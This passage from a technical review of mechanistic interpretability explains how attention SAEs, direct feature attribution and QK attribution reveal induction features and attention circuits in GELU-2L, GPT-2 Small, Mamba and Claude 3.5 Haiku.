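But this explanation for the 68 cases changes the hypothesis by requiring "board" to be a sensible prediction. The proxy tests only whether the feature fires when "A board … A" occurs, and the researchers judged whether "board" was sensible after they knew the feature was off. A fairer test would include this condition in the proxy in advance, for example by requiring that the most recent A came before "board", and then count the false negatives on new text.

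### What 68 misses and a correlation of 0.50 mean

The feature's sensitivity depends on how many true cases there were as well as how many it missed. If N places in the million tokens fitted the pattern and the feature missed 68 of them, its sensitivity is 1 − 68/N, which is 32% if N is 100 and 93% if N is 1,000.

The researchers also found a Pearson correlation of 0.50 between the feature's activation and the proxy over a million tokens. A linear prediction from the proxy would therefore account for only a quarter (0.50²) of the variance in the feature's activation. False positives and false negatives lower the correlation, as does variation in how strongly the feature activates, which also affected the Arabic-script feature.

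Two invented cases show how little the two figures determine together. In both, the feature misses 68 true cases and never fires outside the context:

| Activations in true cases | Missed | Sensitivity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 tokens, all at 5 | 68 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 810 tokens at 1 and 90 tokens at 13 | 68 | 93% | 0.50 |

The feature is unreliable in the first case but very reliable in the second, where almost all of the mismatch comes from its varying strength. The real feature also has false positives, which lower the correlation further. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need the number of places where the proxy was active, and ideally a second correlation calculated only from whether the feature was on or off.

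### Two rival explanations

A good match with the proxy doesn't rule out a broader hypothesis that also covers the proxy's cases. Kissane and colleagues tested two.

The first hypothesis was that the feature responds to induction in general, firing on the second A in "A X … A" whatever X is. To test this, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. Every token in the repeat is a case of induction, so a general induction feature should have fired throughout, but the "board" feature fired only where "board" came next.

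The second was that the feature fires whenever the model confidently predicts "board", with or without induction. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts in which "board" is the obvious next token but hasn't appeared before, such as "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk". The feature stayed off. When they changed the start to mention a classroom "with a chalkboard", the feature fired on the final "chalk". The model confidently predicts "board" in both versions, so its confidence can't explain why the feature fires in only one.

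The chalkboard test doesn't show whether the feature depends on the pair "chalk" and "board" or only on the word "board", because adding "chalkboard" introduces both. The feature could mean "'board' has appeared before and would make sense here", which requires no match between the two occurrences of "chalk". A prompt with "whiteboard" in place of "chalkboard" would separate the two hypotheses.

The same study's patching tests provide a similar control. The researchers took a text in which the feature fired on a repeated "mother" after an earlier "motherboard", and changed "motherboard" to "chalkboard". The feature no longer fired, even though "board" was still in the text. This result favours induction, but it comes from only one text, and the change may also have made "board" a less natural continuation.

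### What the feature changes

For an SAE trained on z, the calculation of a feature's logit weights has one extra step, because the decoder vector must first pass through the attention layer's output matrix:

```
logit weights = W_unembed × W_output × (decoder vector)
```

By this calculation, "board" was the token that the feature promoted most.

The researchers then ablated the feature wherever it fired in 10 million tokens and measured the change in loss. The loss at a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Tokens followed by "board" accounted for 82% of the total increase in loss.

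Suppose the feature raises the probability of "board" from 20% to 60% (these numbers are invented). Where "board" comes next, ablating the feature divides its probability by three and raises the loss by about 1.1. Where another token comes next, ablation doubles that token's probability, because the other tokens now share 80% instead of 40%, and the loss falls by about 0.7. So if the feature only raised the logit of "board", all of the increase in loss would occur where "board" comes next. The 18% of the increase that occurs on other tokens must have another source. The feature may also promote other tokens, the MLP may respond to it, or the change in the length of the residual stream may rescale everything else.

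The 82% is also a share of the feature's total effect on the loss, so it doesn't measure how large that effect was. A feature with a tiny effect could still have 82% of it fall on "board".

A feature in the last attention layer can affect the output in only two ways, directly or through the MLP that follows. Kissane and colleagues used path patching to ablate each path separately:

| What they ablated | Share of the loss increase where "board" was next |
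|---|---|
| The feature everywhere | 82% |
| The direct path | 84% |
| The path through the MLP | 55% |

Ablating the path through the MLP raised the loss less often and by smaller amounts than ablating the direct path, so the feature acts mainly by promoting "board" directly. But almost half of the loss increase from ablating the MLP path fell on tokens other than "board", so the MLP apparently does something with the feature that the name "'board' is next" doesn't cover. The researchers left this other effect for future work.

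### Which heads activate the feature

Because the SAE receives the heads' results side by side, researchers can calculate exactly how much each head contributes to a feature's activation. Before the ReLU, the activation is the dot product of the encoder vector w with the joined list z, plus a bias. The dot product of two long vectors is the sum of the dot products of their blocks, so

```
activation before ReLU = w·z + bias
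                       = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + w8·z8 + bias
```

where w1 is the block of the encoder vector that belongs to the first head, and z1 is that head's result. Each product is one head's contribution. Kissane and colleagues call this method *direct feature attribution* (DFA).

They then split each head's contribution by *source token*, the token from which the head brought the information. A head's result is the sum of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions, each multiplied by the attention that the head pays to it. The contribution of one head from one source token is therefore

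```
(attention to the source token) × (the head's encoder block · value vector at the source token)
```

Take the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black", and suppose that only two heads contribute and that they attend only to the first "black" and to "board". With invented numbers, the contributions might be:

| Head | Source token | Attention | Encoder block · value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
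| X | board | 0.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| X | black | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Y | board | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Y | black | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to 5.2, and adding the bias of −0.7 gives an activation of 4.5. Head X contributes 4.7 of the 5.2, and head Y contributes 0.5. The whole 5.2 comes from the source token "board", because the two contributions from "black" cancel out.

A reader of the post questioned whether the feature's activation could be split among the heads, since it is the output of a ReLU, which isn't linear. The researchers replied that they always use the value before the ReLU. This value is a linear function of z and equals the final activation whenever the feature is on. The reader accepted this answer, and the researchers clarified the point in the post.

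The reply is correct when the feature fires, as it does on the tokens they analysed. When the feature is off, the contributions and the bias sum to zero or less and the ReLU sets the activation to zero, so the contributions no longer account for its value. The split can also mislead near the threshold. Suppose head X contributes 0.6, head Y contributes 0.5 and the bias is −1. The activation is 0.1, and removing either head turns the feature off, so X is no more necessary than Y despite its larger contribution.

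DFA has an advantage over ablating heads in earlier layers and measuring the output, because no later component can compensate. The heads of one layer work in parallel and their results go straight into the SAE, so removing one head lowers the sum by exactly its contribution.

The researchers calculated the contributions at every activation of the "board" feature in 10 million tokens. Head 1.6 accounted for 94% of what they call the variance explained. To get this figure, they squared each contribution, added up the squares for each head, and divided by the total for all the heads:

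```
share of a head = (sum of its squared contributions) / (sum of all heads' squared contributions)
```

Squaring exaggerates the lead of the largest contributor. In the table above, X supplies 4.7 of the 5.2, or 90%, but its share by this formula is 22.09/22.34, or 99%. If the other seven heads each contributed the same positive amount at every token, a share of 94% would mean that head 1.6 supplied only about 60% of the sum, and that each of the others contributed less than a tenth as much as head 1.6. So the 94% is good evidence that no other head contributes nearly as much as head 1.6, but it doesn't mean that the feature would keep 94% of its activation without the other heads.

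### Which tokens the head copies from

Next, the researchers split the contribution of head 1.6 by source token. Across all activations, most of it came from "board" tokens, again measured by squared contributions. For activations above 5, the share was over 99.9%. In the example, head 1.6 copies information from the earlier "board", as the standard account of induction predicts.

A source token can contribute a lot even if the head attends to it only weakly, provided its value vector matches the encoder well. The researchers therefore also checked the attention and found that head 1.6 attends mostly to "board" tokens when the feature is active.

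The proxy may miss cases of fuzzy "board" induction, but this probably doesn't explain all the false positives. In such cases, the head should still copy from an earlier "board". However, the share of "board" source tokens was lower when the researchers included weak activations. This suggests that some weak activations have a different cause, unless the head copied from variants such as "boards" and the researchers did not count these as "board" tokens.

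Researchers can continue the same arithmetic further back. If they hold the attention weights and the normalisation scale fixed, a value vector is a linear function of the residual stream at the source token, and they can split that stream into SAE features or the outputs of earlier components. Kissane and colleagues call this *recursive* DFA. In one example, they trace a feature in layer 3 of GPT-2 Small on the prompt "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She". At "She", the feature gets information from the token "anda", where two residual stream features contribute, one that responds to names ending in "anda" and one that responds to "Amanda". Their tool follows only connections between attention layers, because MLPs aren't linear and the method can't pass through them.

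### Which earlier head makes the match possible

For the first layer of GELU-2L, the researchers used activation patching instead. They compared two versions of a text:

- In the clean version, "motherboard" appears first and "mother" comes up again later. The feature fires on the later "mother".
- In the corrupted version, the first word is "chalkboard". The later "mother" no longer matches anything that came before "board", so the feature is off.

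The researchers patched the output of one first-layer head at a time, in both directions, at the position of the first "board". They measured the activation of the "board" feature rather than a logit, and scaled it so that 0 was its value on the corrupted text and 1 its value on the clean text. Measuring an SAE feature let them look for its causes without also measuring everything that happens after it.

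The token at the patched position is "board" in both versions, and only the token before it differs. If patching a head at "board" changes the feature's activation, that head must have moved information about the preceding token to that position. The researchers found that head 0.2 was necessary for the feature to activate. They had separately measured how much each head attends to the preceding token in random text, which showed that head 0.2 is a previous-token head.

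This matches the two steps of induction. Head 0.2 marks the first "board" as coming after "mother". At the later "mother", head 1.6 finds this mark, attends to "board" and copies it. The patching experiment supports only the marking and matching, because the copied token is the same in both versions. DFA provides the evidence for the copying.

The evidence for this last step is also the weakest. The researchers patched only one text and said they didn't have time to work out the whole circuit. DFA takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why head 1.6 attends to "board" rather than to another token, which depends on the head's queries and keys.

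### Why "board" is an easy case

Several things made this feature unusually easy to study. Researchers had already worked out how induction works in small transformers, so Kissane and colleagues knew which heads and tokens to look for. The context is a simple pattern of tokens, so a short program can find most instances. The model has one layer before the feature and only an MLP after it. In a deeper model, later attention heads could move the feature's information to other tokens, and an effect on the final prediction could pass through many components. *Universal Response* (2024) observed that nobody had yet extended the full two-step account of induction from two-layer toy models to larger ones.

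Unlike many attention features, the "board" feature also depends mainly on one head. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the attention layers of two models with thousands of small units, each of which writes a single direction to the residual stream. One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction for the word "you", much as the "board" feature does for "board", but it is split almost equally between two of the model's original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, both induction heads. About 25% of the units were spread over several heads.

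For such a feature, DFA would still give each head's exact contribution, but these would be harder to interpret because each head's attention pattern also reflects its other functions. A researcher who looked at one head's pattern could easily mistake attention that serves another function for the cause of the feature's activation.

In preliminary work, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (*Progress on Attention*) found signs that such spreading is common. They trained dictionaries of 100,000 attention features on a layer of an 18-layer model and let each feature combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked harder to interpret. Induction was among the cleaner behaviours, since its features relied mainly on known induction heads.

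The spreading may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, the two layers with the clearest induction heads, and compared it with separate SAEs for each layer. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features. If an induction feature is partly in layer 4 and partly in layer 10, then DFA on one layer would describe that layer's part correctly but miss the other. Ablating one part might have little effect, because the other part would remain.

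Attention SAEs themselves do work in larger models. Kissane and colleagues trained one for every layer of GPT-2 Small and one for the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2B, and read 30 random features from each:

| Model | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L, second layer | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small, all 12 layers | 3 to 21 | 76% to 99% | 60% to 97% |
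| Gemma 2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The percentages in the last column are imprecise because each SAE had only 30 features rated. The 95% confidence interval is 65% to 94% for GELU-2L and 47% to 83% for Gemma 2B, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Kissane and colleagues also rated the features themselves. They found induction features in several of these models, and Jermyn and colleagues found them in their own attention SAEs, so features like "board" are not limited to a two-layer transformer. In GELU-2L alone, Kissane and colleagues found several hundred candidate induction features for other tokens.

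## Families of features and the roles of attention heads

If the "board" feature is typical, an SAE should contain similar features for many other tokens, and researchers should be able to find them without repeating the whole case study for each one. Kissane and colleagues looked for such features in the same two-layer model, GELU-2L. They used the SAE's weights to pick out features that depend on a known induction head, then ran the model on text to check that these features behave as induction features should.

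### A search for induction features

A decoder vector in this SAE has one block for each of the layer's eight heads, and a long block means that the SAE uses the feature to rebuild a large part of that head's result. *Weight-based head attribution* turns the lengths of the blocks into shares:

```
score of head k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d_1‖ + ‖d_2‖ + … + ‖d_8‖)
```

Here ‖d_k‖ is the length of the block that belongs to head k. The researchers kept every feature for which head 1.6, the induction head behind "board", scored at least 0.6. This gave them 586 candidates.

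The threshold of 0.6 is strict. If the other seven blocks are equally long, the block for head 1.6 must be more than ten times as long as each of them to reach it. Computing the score requires no text, so it is quick to do for a whole dictionary. However, the score measures what the feature writes into the reconstruction, whereas DFA measures what activates the feature, so the two can give different results.

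The second test checks behaviour:

1. Take the token B that the feature promotes most, according to its logit weights.
2. Collect 200 random texts that contain B.
3. Wherever a pair A B occurs for the first time, check that the feature is off at A.
4. Wherever the same pair occurs again, check that the feature is on at A.

A feature passes if it fires in more than 60% of the places where it should under the induction rule. As a control, the researchers tested 500 features for which head 1.6 scored below 0.1.

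| Features tested | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1.6 scores at least 0.6 | 586 | 450 (77%) |
| Head 1.6 scores below 0.1 | 500 | 3 (0.6%) |

A similar search worked in GPT-2 Small. Layer 6 has one known induction head, 6.9. Of the 158 features that depended mainly on it, 117 passed the behavioural test, and none of the controls did.

Kissane and colleagues call the method a crude proof of concept that probably has many false positives and false negatives. The behavioural test examines only places where B comes next, so it provides little information about how often a feature fires elsewhere. A feature that means "B has appeared before and would make sense here" would also pass, whether or not A matches anything. The researchers suggest using DFA to confirm that the information comes from an earlier B, but they had not yet done so. The test also counts only exact repeats, although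 induction can be looser. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes "fuzzy" induction as induction over features instead of tokens.

The researchers report that the family makes up about 5% of the SAE's live features. That figure is consistent with counting all 586 candidates, but the 450 that passed make up about 3.6%.

An ablation gave further support. When the researchers replaced the output of head 1.6 with its mean on 5,120 random texts, 443 of the 450 features turned off. The mean was a reasonable replacement because the signal for any one token is rare in random text, so it nearly vanishes from the average.

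The search also turned up features that depend on head 1.6 but failed the induction test almost completely. Three of them seemed to predict parts of computer code. The researchers measured the model's loss on the tokens where each feature was active, and then ablated either head 1.6 or head 1.0, which served as a control:

| What the feature seems to predict | Normal loss | Without head 1.6 | Without head 1.0 |
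|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation in code | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Underscores in code | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Variable names in code | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

So head 1.6 matters at these tokens, though other features from the same head may account for some of the damage. Variable names also recur constantly in code, and the test for exact pairs doesn't rule out looser copying. Still, "induction head" probably doesn't fully describe what this head does. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature that induction heads may be only part of broader, distributed feature circuits.

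A search like this must start from a known induction head. Researchers normally find one by running the model on repeated random tokens, but the weights also give some evidence. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) computes a number for each head that reflects how strongly the head is tied to the model's encoding of position. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads had very low values, and the rank correlation between this number and the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. Many other heads also have low values, so a low value is not enough to identify an induction head.

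### What one feature per token would require

The 450 features cover less than 1% of GELU-2L's roughly 50,000 tokens. An induction feature for every token would require about three times as many features as this SAE has.

Other families may be just as large. In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues found features that fire on a repeated token and take their information from its earlier occurrence, rather than from the token that followed that occurrence. They also found features that lower the logit of a token that appeared earlier, and features that each predict a particular name. If many families need one feature per token or per name, a dictionary that covers them all could be too large to train in practice. Most of its features would also be rare, and SAEs have trouble learning rare features.

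However, the model doesn't need a separate mechanism for each token. An induction head copies every token with the same value and output matrices, and in GELU-2L its result is a list of only 64 numbers. The hundreds of separate features may therefore come from the way an SAE divides up activations. It has to describe each activation with a few active features, and a feature for each common token is an efficient way to do that.

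### Features built by several heads or by one

Kissane and colleagues compared the "board" feature, which depends mainly on one head, with two features from the same SAE that are unrelated to induction.

The first feature fires inside questions that start with "Which" and mainly promotes the question mark. The proxy marked up to ten tokens after "Which", stopping at punctuation, and matched the feature well at high activations. The false positives at mid-range activations were all questions with a lowercase "which", so these errors came from the proxy.

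Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variance in this feature's activation, and all three mainly brought information from "Which" tokens. Across all the heads, these tokens explained more than half of the variance, and over 95% when the activation was above 2. But in one text with two questions, head 1.7 attended mostly to the latest "Which", while head 1.3 divided its attention about equally between both.

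The heads may carry out one computation together, or the SAE may have merged several slightly different signals into one feature. For example, one head might attend to the first word of the sentence and another to the word after the last question mark. In most questions both would attend to "Which", so DFA couldn't distinguish them. The researchers did not determine which explanation is correct. They also could not explain why DFA showed that head 1.5 was important while the decoder weights did not.

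To see what happens before the attention layer, they patched the first layer's outputs between a text that activated the feature and one that didn't. The MLP mattered much more than attention, and the most important position was "Which" itself. They decomposed the MLP's output there with a second SAE and found one prominent feature, which appeared to represent the token "Which".

The other feature fires in text about pets and promotes words such as "dog" and "canine". It often stays on for the rest of the text, whereas the "Which" feature turns off when the question ends. Head 1.1 is mostly responsible for activating the pet feature. It attends to earlier words about pets, which explain over 90% of the variance when the activation is above 2.

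A single head is well suited to this job because it can attend to any number of earlier pet words and average over them. The proxy was cruder than the one for "Which" because it marked every token after the first mention of a pet. After a passing reference to a dog, it would label all the remaining text as being about pets.

### Two induction heads with different roles

Olsson and colleagues observed that language models have many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. Kissane and colleagues used features to look for differences between two of them, heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 Small. They took the ten features with the highest weight-based attribution to each head and read the texts that activated them. The features for head 5.1 tended to fire when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text. For instance, in the pattern "A B C … A B", such a feature would fire on the second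 B and promote C.

A longer match is useful when a token has been followed by several different tokens. Suppose a text contains "fed the cat" and "walked the dog", and then ends with "fed the". Matching only "the" leaves both "cat" and "dog" as candidates, but matching "fed the" leaves only "cat".

Ten features are a small sample, and sorting them by attribution can hide a head's less prominent roles, so the researchers tested the idea again without the SAE. They generated sequences of random tokens with a repeated stretch, or *prefix*, of varying length, and measured each head's average attention to the token that should come next. Head 5.1's average was below 0.3 with a one-token prefix and rose to over 0.7 with longer prefixes. Head 5.5's average was already 0.7 with one token.

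They then found real text with a repeated prefix of two tokens and replaced one token of the prefix with a random one, so that only a single token still matched:

| Head | Average score with the long prefix | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 5.5 | not reported | 0.43 |

Head 5.1 nearly stopped doing induction, while head 5.5 continued. In a random sample of ordinary text, head 5.1 also attended mostly to tokens that followed a long match, while head 5.5 attended mostly to tokens that followed a match of only one token.

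Attention scores alone don't prove that a head promotes the token it attends to. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that even in a model with standard training, two of the ten heads with the highest attention scores on this kind of test made the correct token less likely. Kissane and colleagues also measured the direct effect on the correct token's logit, which rose sharply with longer prefixes for head 5.1 but stayed about the same for head 5.5.

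This division of labour may be specific to some models. "Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching" had earlier found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model without MLPs. Models may also have several induction heads for reasons besides specialisation. "Mechanistic Data Attribution" (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, found signs of compensation in Pythia-160M, where some heads had higher induction scores when others had much lower ones. In the much smaller Pythia-14M, the scores mostly moved in the same direction, by no more than about 0.1.

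### The word "and" in the indirect-object task

Features also helped to explain a part of a well-known circuit that earlier work had left open. In *indirect object identification*, a model has to complete a sentence such as "After John and Mary left the office, John gave a key to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. "Interpretability in the Wild", a 2023 study of GPT-2 Small, had described how groups of attention heads solve the task:

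1. At the second "John", induction heads and related heads detect that the name is a repeat. They write this to the residual stream, along with a signal about where the first "John" was.
2. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. There it makes later heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", whose name they copy to the output.

The study did not determine what the position signal consisted of. It could have been, for example, the place of the first "John" in the text or its distance from the second.

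Kissane and colleagues first checked whether their SAEs preserved the information needed for the task. They replaced each attention layer's output with its reconstruction and measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. For layers 1 to 6, this difference stayed close to normal. The reconstructions for layers 0, 7 and 8 lowered it noticeably, and those for the last layers distorted the model's predictions in other ways. The researchers could therefore study the induction heads in layers 5 and 6 but couldn't follow the whole circuit through features.

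Hundreds of layer 5 features fired at the second "John" in at least one of their prompts. The researchers set each one to zero in turn and kept the reconstruction error. Only three features lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. Path patching into the heads that receive the signal in layers 7 and 8 picked out the same three. Which of them mattered depended on the order of the names:

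| Start of the prompt | Important features in layer 5 |
|---|---|
| "John and Mary … John" | two that fire on a repeated token that earlier came before "and" |
| "Mary and John … John" | one that fires on a repeated token that earlier came after "and" |

This suggested that the signal depends only on whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

The features come mainly from head 5.5, and the first row fits what an induction head does. In "John and Mary … John", the first "John" is followed by "and", so the induction rule predicts "and" after the second. A feature for "a repeated token that came before 'and'" is therefore very close to a feature for "'and' is next by induction", which is similar to the "board" feature. But the next word here is "gave", and the model uses the feature to determine which name to output several tokens later. Knowing only that the feature promotes "and"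 would not reveal its role in this task.

The researchers tested the hypothesis without features. They ran the model on the original prompt, but at the second "John" they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with those from an altered prompt. To measure the damage, they compared it with that of setting the same outputs to zero:

```
share kept = (difference after patching − difference with zeros)
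             / (normal difference − difference with zeros)
```

The first altered prompt left the repeated name in the same position relative to "and", but used different names, added text at the beginning, and put more text between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The model still kept 93% of the logit difference, so the signal can't depend much on the particular names, their absolute positions or the distance between them.

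The second altered prompt changed only "and", to "alongside". If the signal meant "the first name in the sentence" or "the second name", this should have made little difference. Instead, the model kept only 43%. Other replacements also did damage:

| Replacement for "and" | Share of the logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | 43% |
| a comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
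| including | 29% |

Together, the two results are good evidence that the word "and" matters, but it may not be the whole signal, because the model kept between 29% and 68% of the difference without it. The features may respond partly to words with a similar meaning, which would explain why "plus" did the least damage, or the heads may also carry some information about the order of the names. The percentages also depend on the comparison with zeroed outputs. If zeroing the outputs does extra damage by putting the model into an unfamiliar state, every share in the table is too high.

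### Evidence from other researchers and another kind of model

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small and also found what they call a huge family of induction features. Their main example is a feature that promotes single capital letters. It fires on the second "Web" and promotes "M" in the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM."

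Tracing the feature's activation back through earlier features showed that one feature for the first "M" supplied 35% of it. Seven others, which represented either "M" or single capital letters in general, supplied another 33%. Most of this came through head 5.1. This fits the head's bias toward long prefixes, since "in Web" appears before both occurrences of "M". The example also shows that an induction feature can cover a group of tokens, so the family may need fewer features than the vocabulary has tokens.

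Ge and colleagues also studied the indirect-object task and found that the model uses different features but largely the same heads for the two orders of names. When "John" came first, the second "John" activated an induction feature that promoted "and", much as in the analysis by Kissane and colleagues. This agreement between separately trained SAEs makes it less likely that the "and" features are an accident of one training run. However, Ge and colleagues analysed individual prompts and caution that their results may not apply to other prompts.

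Induction also occurs in models without attention heads. Mamba is a language model that carries information forward in a *state*, a set of numbers in each layer that it updates at every token. Before each update, a small convolution mixes the current token's information with that of the three tokens before it. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data.

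They first trained SAEs on both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature that correlated best with it over a million tokens. These best correlations averaged 0.68, compared with 0.73 between two Pythia models trained from different random starting points. On average, then, changing the architecture reduced the correlation only slightly more than retraining did. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single token.

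This comparison covers features of all kinds, and the team did not single out induction features in Mamba. Instead, they used path patching to find the induction circuit, on random sequences of the form "A B … A":

- **Where Mamba stores the pair.** They replaced the state just before the second A with the state from a sequence that had a different B. In layer 17, this lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10. Layer 20 had a much smaller effect, and most other layers had almost none.
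- **When the information enters the state.** They replaced the input to the layer 17 state at one position at a time. Only the position *after* B had a large effect, and it lowered the logit by 9 to 17.
- **How A and B come together.** Changing either A or B in the input to the convolution lowered the logit by at least 8. The convolution therefore combines the two tokens, as a previous-token head does in a transformer.

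Mamba differs from a transformer mainly in this one-token delay, since a transformer's induction head takes its information directly from B. Wang and colleagues call this the *off-by-one* pattern. They also saw it in an early look at the indirect-object task, where information about each name entered the state one token after the name. The architecture doesn't force the delay, since at B the convolution already has access to both A and B, and the researchers don't know why Mamba learns it. Because of the delay, a test modelled on the "board" study would miss the source in Mamba if it checked only for information entering at the earlier "board".

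## Why attention brings the information that switches a feature on

For the "board" feature, DFA identified the head that supplied the information and the token it came from. But DFA takes the attention weights as given, so it did not explain why head 1.6 attended to the earlier "board". If the head had attended to some other token, DFA would have measured that token's contribution just as exactly.

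Attribution graphs, which trace a prediction back through many features, have the same gap when researchers freeze the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier graph of this prompt showed that "Sally" features on the first "Sally" raised the logit of "Sally" at the end. It showed that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to the first "Sally", but not why it attended there. Earlier in 2025, Jermyn and colleagues had called this question the core remaining problem in the study of attention. SAEs trained on attention outputs can't answer it, because they receive the result only after the head has attended.

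### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A head's attention score depends on two residual stream vectors: x at the attending position (the query side) and y at the attended position (the key side). Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score is

```
score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_QK y,   where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K
```

The score is *bilinear*, which means that it is linear in x when y is fixed, and linear in y when x is fixed. An SAE writes each vector as a sum of decoder vectors d multiplied by their activations a, plus a bias b and a reconstruction error e:

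```
x = Σ_i a_i d_i + b + e
y = Σ_j a_j d_j + b′ + e′
```

Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of active features:

```
score = Σ_i Σ_j  a_i a_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j)  +  terms that contain a bias or an error
```

This is called *QK attribution*. If the model normalises the residual stream before the head reads it, researchers hold the scale fixed, as they do for the direct logit effect, so that the terms add up exactly to the score. For standard heads, the part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

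Suppose a text reads "A dog barked. The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and consider the attention from the last "cat" to "sat". With invented numbers, two features are active on each side:

| | Key: "previous token was 'cat'", activation 3 | Key: "verb", activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "current token is 'cat'", activation 2** | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| **Query: "a verb is due", activation 1** | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 |

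If the bias and error terms are zero, the score is 5.0. Most of the score comes from the match that defines induction, and a smaller part comes from a general preference for verbs. Removing the key feature "previous token was 'cat'" deletes the first column and lowers the score to 1.7.

Ge and colleagues had already split attention scores in this way for GPT-2 in 2024. Kamath and colleagues added a systematic way to find which heads need explaining. For each link from a source feature in one layer to a target feature in the next, they calculate every head's share, or *head loading*:

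```
head loading = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × (attention of head h to the source token)
```

Here v_s and v_t are the decoder vectors of the source and target features, a_s and a_t are their activations, and O_h V_h is the head's OV circuit. An SAE was trained on the residual stream at every layer so that each link crosses only one layer, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed.

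### "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues first looked at the heads that carry "Sally" from its first occurrence to the second "Aunt", where it activates features that promote "Sally" as the next token. A small set of heads carried most of this information. Their attention scores came from two kinds of match, one that favours any name and one that favours the names of aunts and uncles.

The second match requires the first "Sally" to carry the information that it is an aunt's name, so an earlier head must have put it there. The researchers found many links from "Aunt" features on the first "Aunt" to "last token was Aunt" features on "Sally", nearly all through the same few heads. This is the previous-token step of induction. But the feature pair that explained most of the attention was more specific than "the token before this one". The query feature was "first name", and the key feature was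 "title preceding a name", which also fires on words such as "Mr."

To test the account, the researchers chose heads with high head loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", and changed the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally". They changed only the input to these heads' QK circuits, so the information the heads could copy stayed the same. When they steered the features negatively, the model stopped doing induction and predicted common names for aunts instead. The intervention had therefore removed the link to this text without damaging the model's ability to predict the right kind of word.

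The researchers had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect they needed so many because of self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. The result is strong evidence that these features direct the attention in this case, but the researchers tested a single prompt and used negative feature values, which never occur naturally in an SAE.

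A second prompt ends with "Aunt Mary" after an earlier "Aunt Mary Sue", and the model continues with "Sue". Here Kamath and colleagues found two matches that work in parallel:

- "Mary" on the query side matches "token after 'Mary'" on the key side.
- "Name of aunt or uncle" on the query side matches the same feature on the key side.

The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. In a table like the one above, the large numbers would lie on the diagonal. A single comparison between one query direction and one key direction can't produce that pattern, so the attention score is the sum of at least two separate comparisons. Both are useful here because the earlier "Mary" is also part of an aunt's name but does not come after "Mary". The researchers say even this account is heavily simplified. They also found that the query-side bias interacts with name features, and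 these heads seem to favour names whatever the current token is.

### When the choice of head carries the answer

An analysis with frozen attention sometimes misses nearly the whole computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question says "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the computation they expected, in which the model works out the banana's color and compares it with the stated one.

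Researchers traced the answer "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" back to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from "banana", much of it from generic noun features. The inputs differed slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

The difference was in which heads carried the input. What the researchers call *concordance heads* attended from the color to "banana" in the yellow prompt, while *discordance heads* did so in the red prompt. QK attribution showed that this happened because the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite.

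The researchers then returned to the yellow prompt and strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering.

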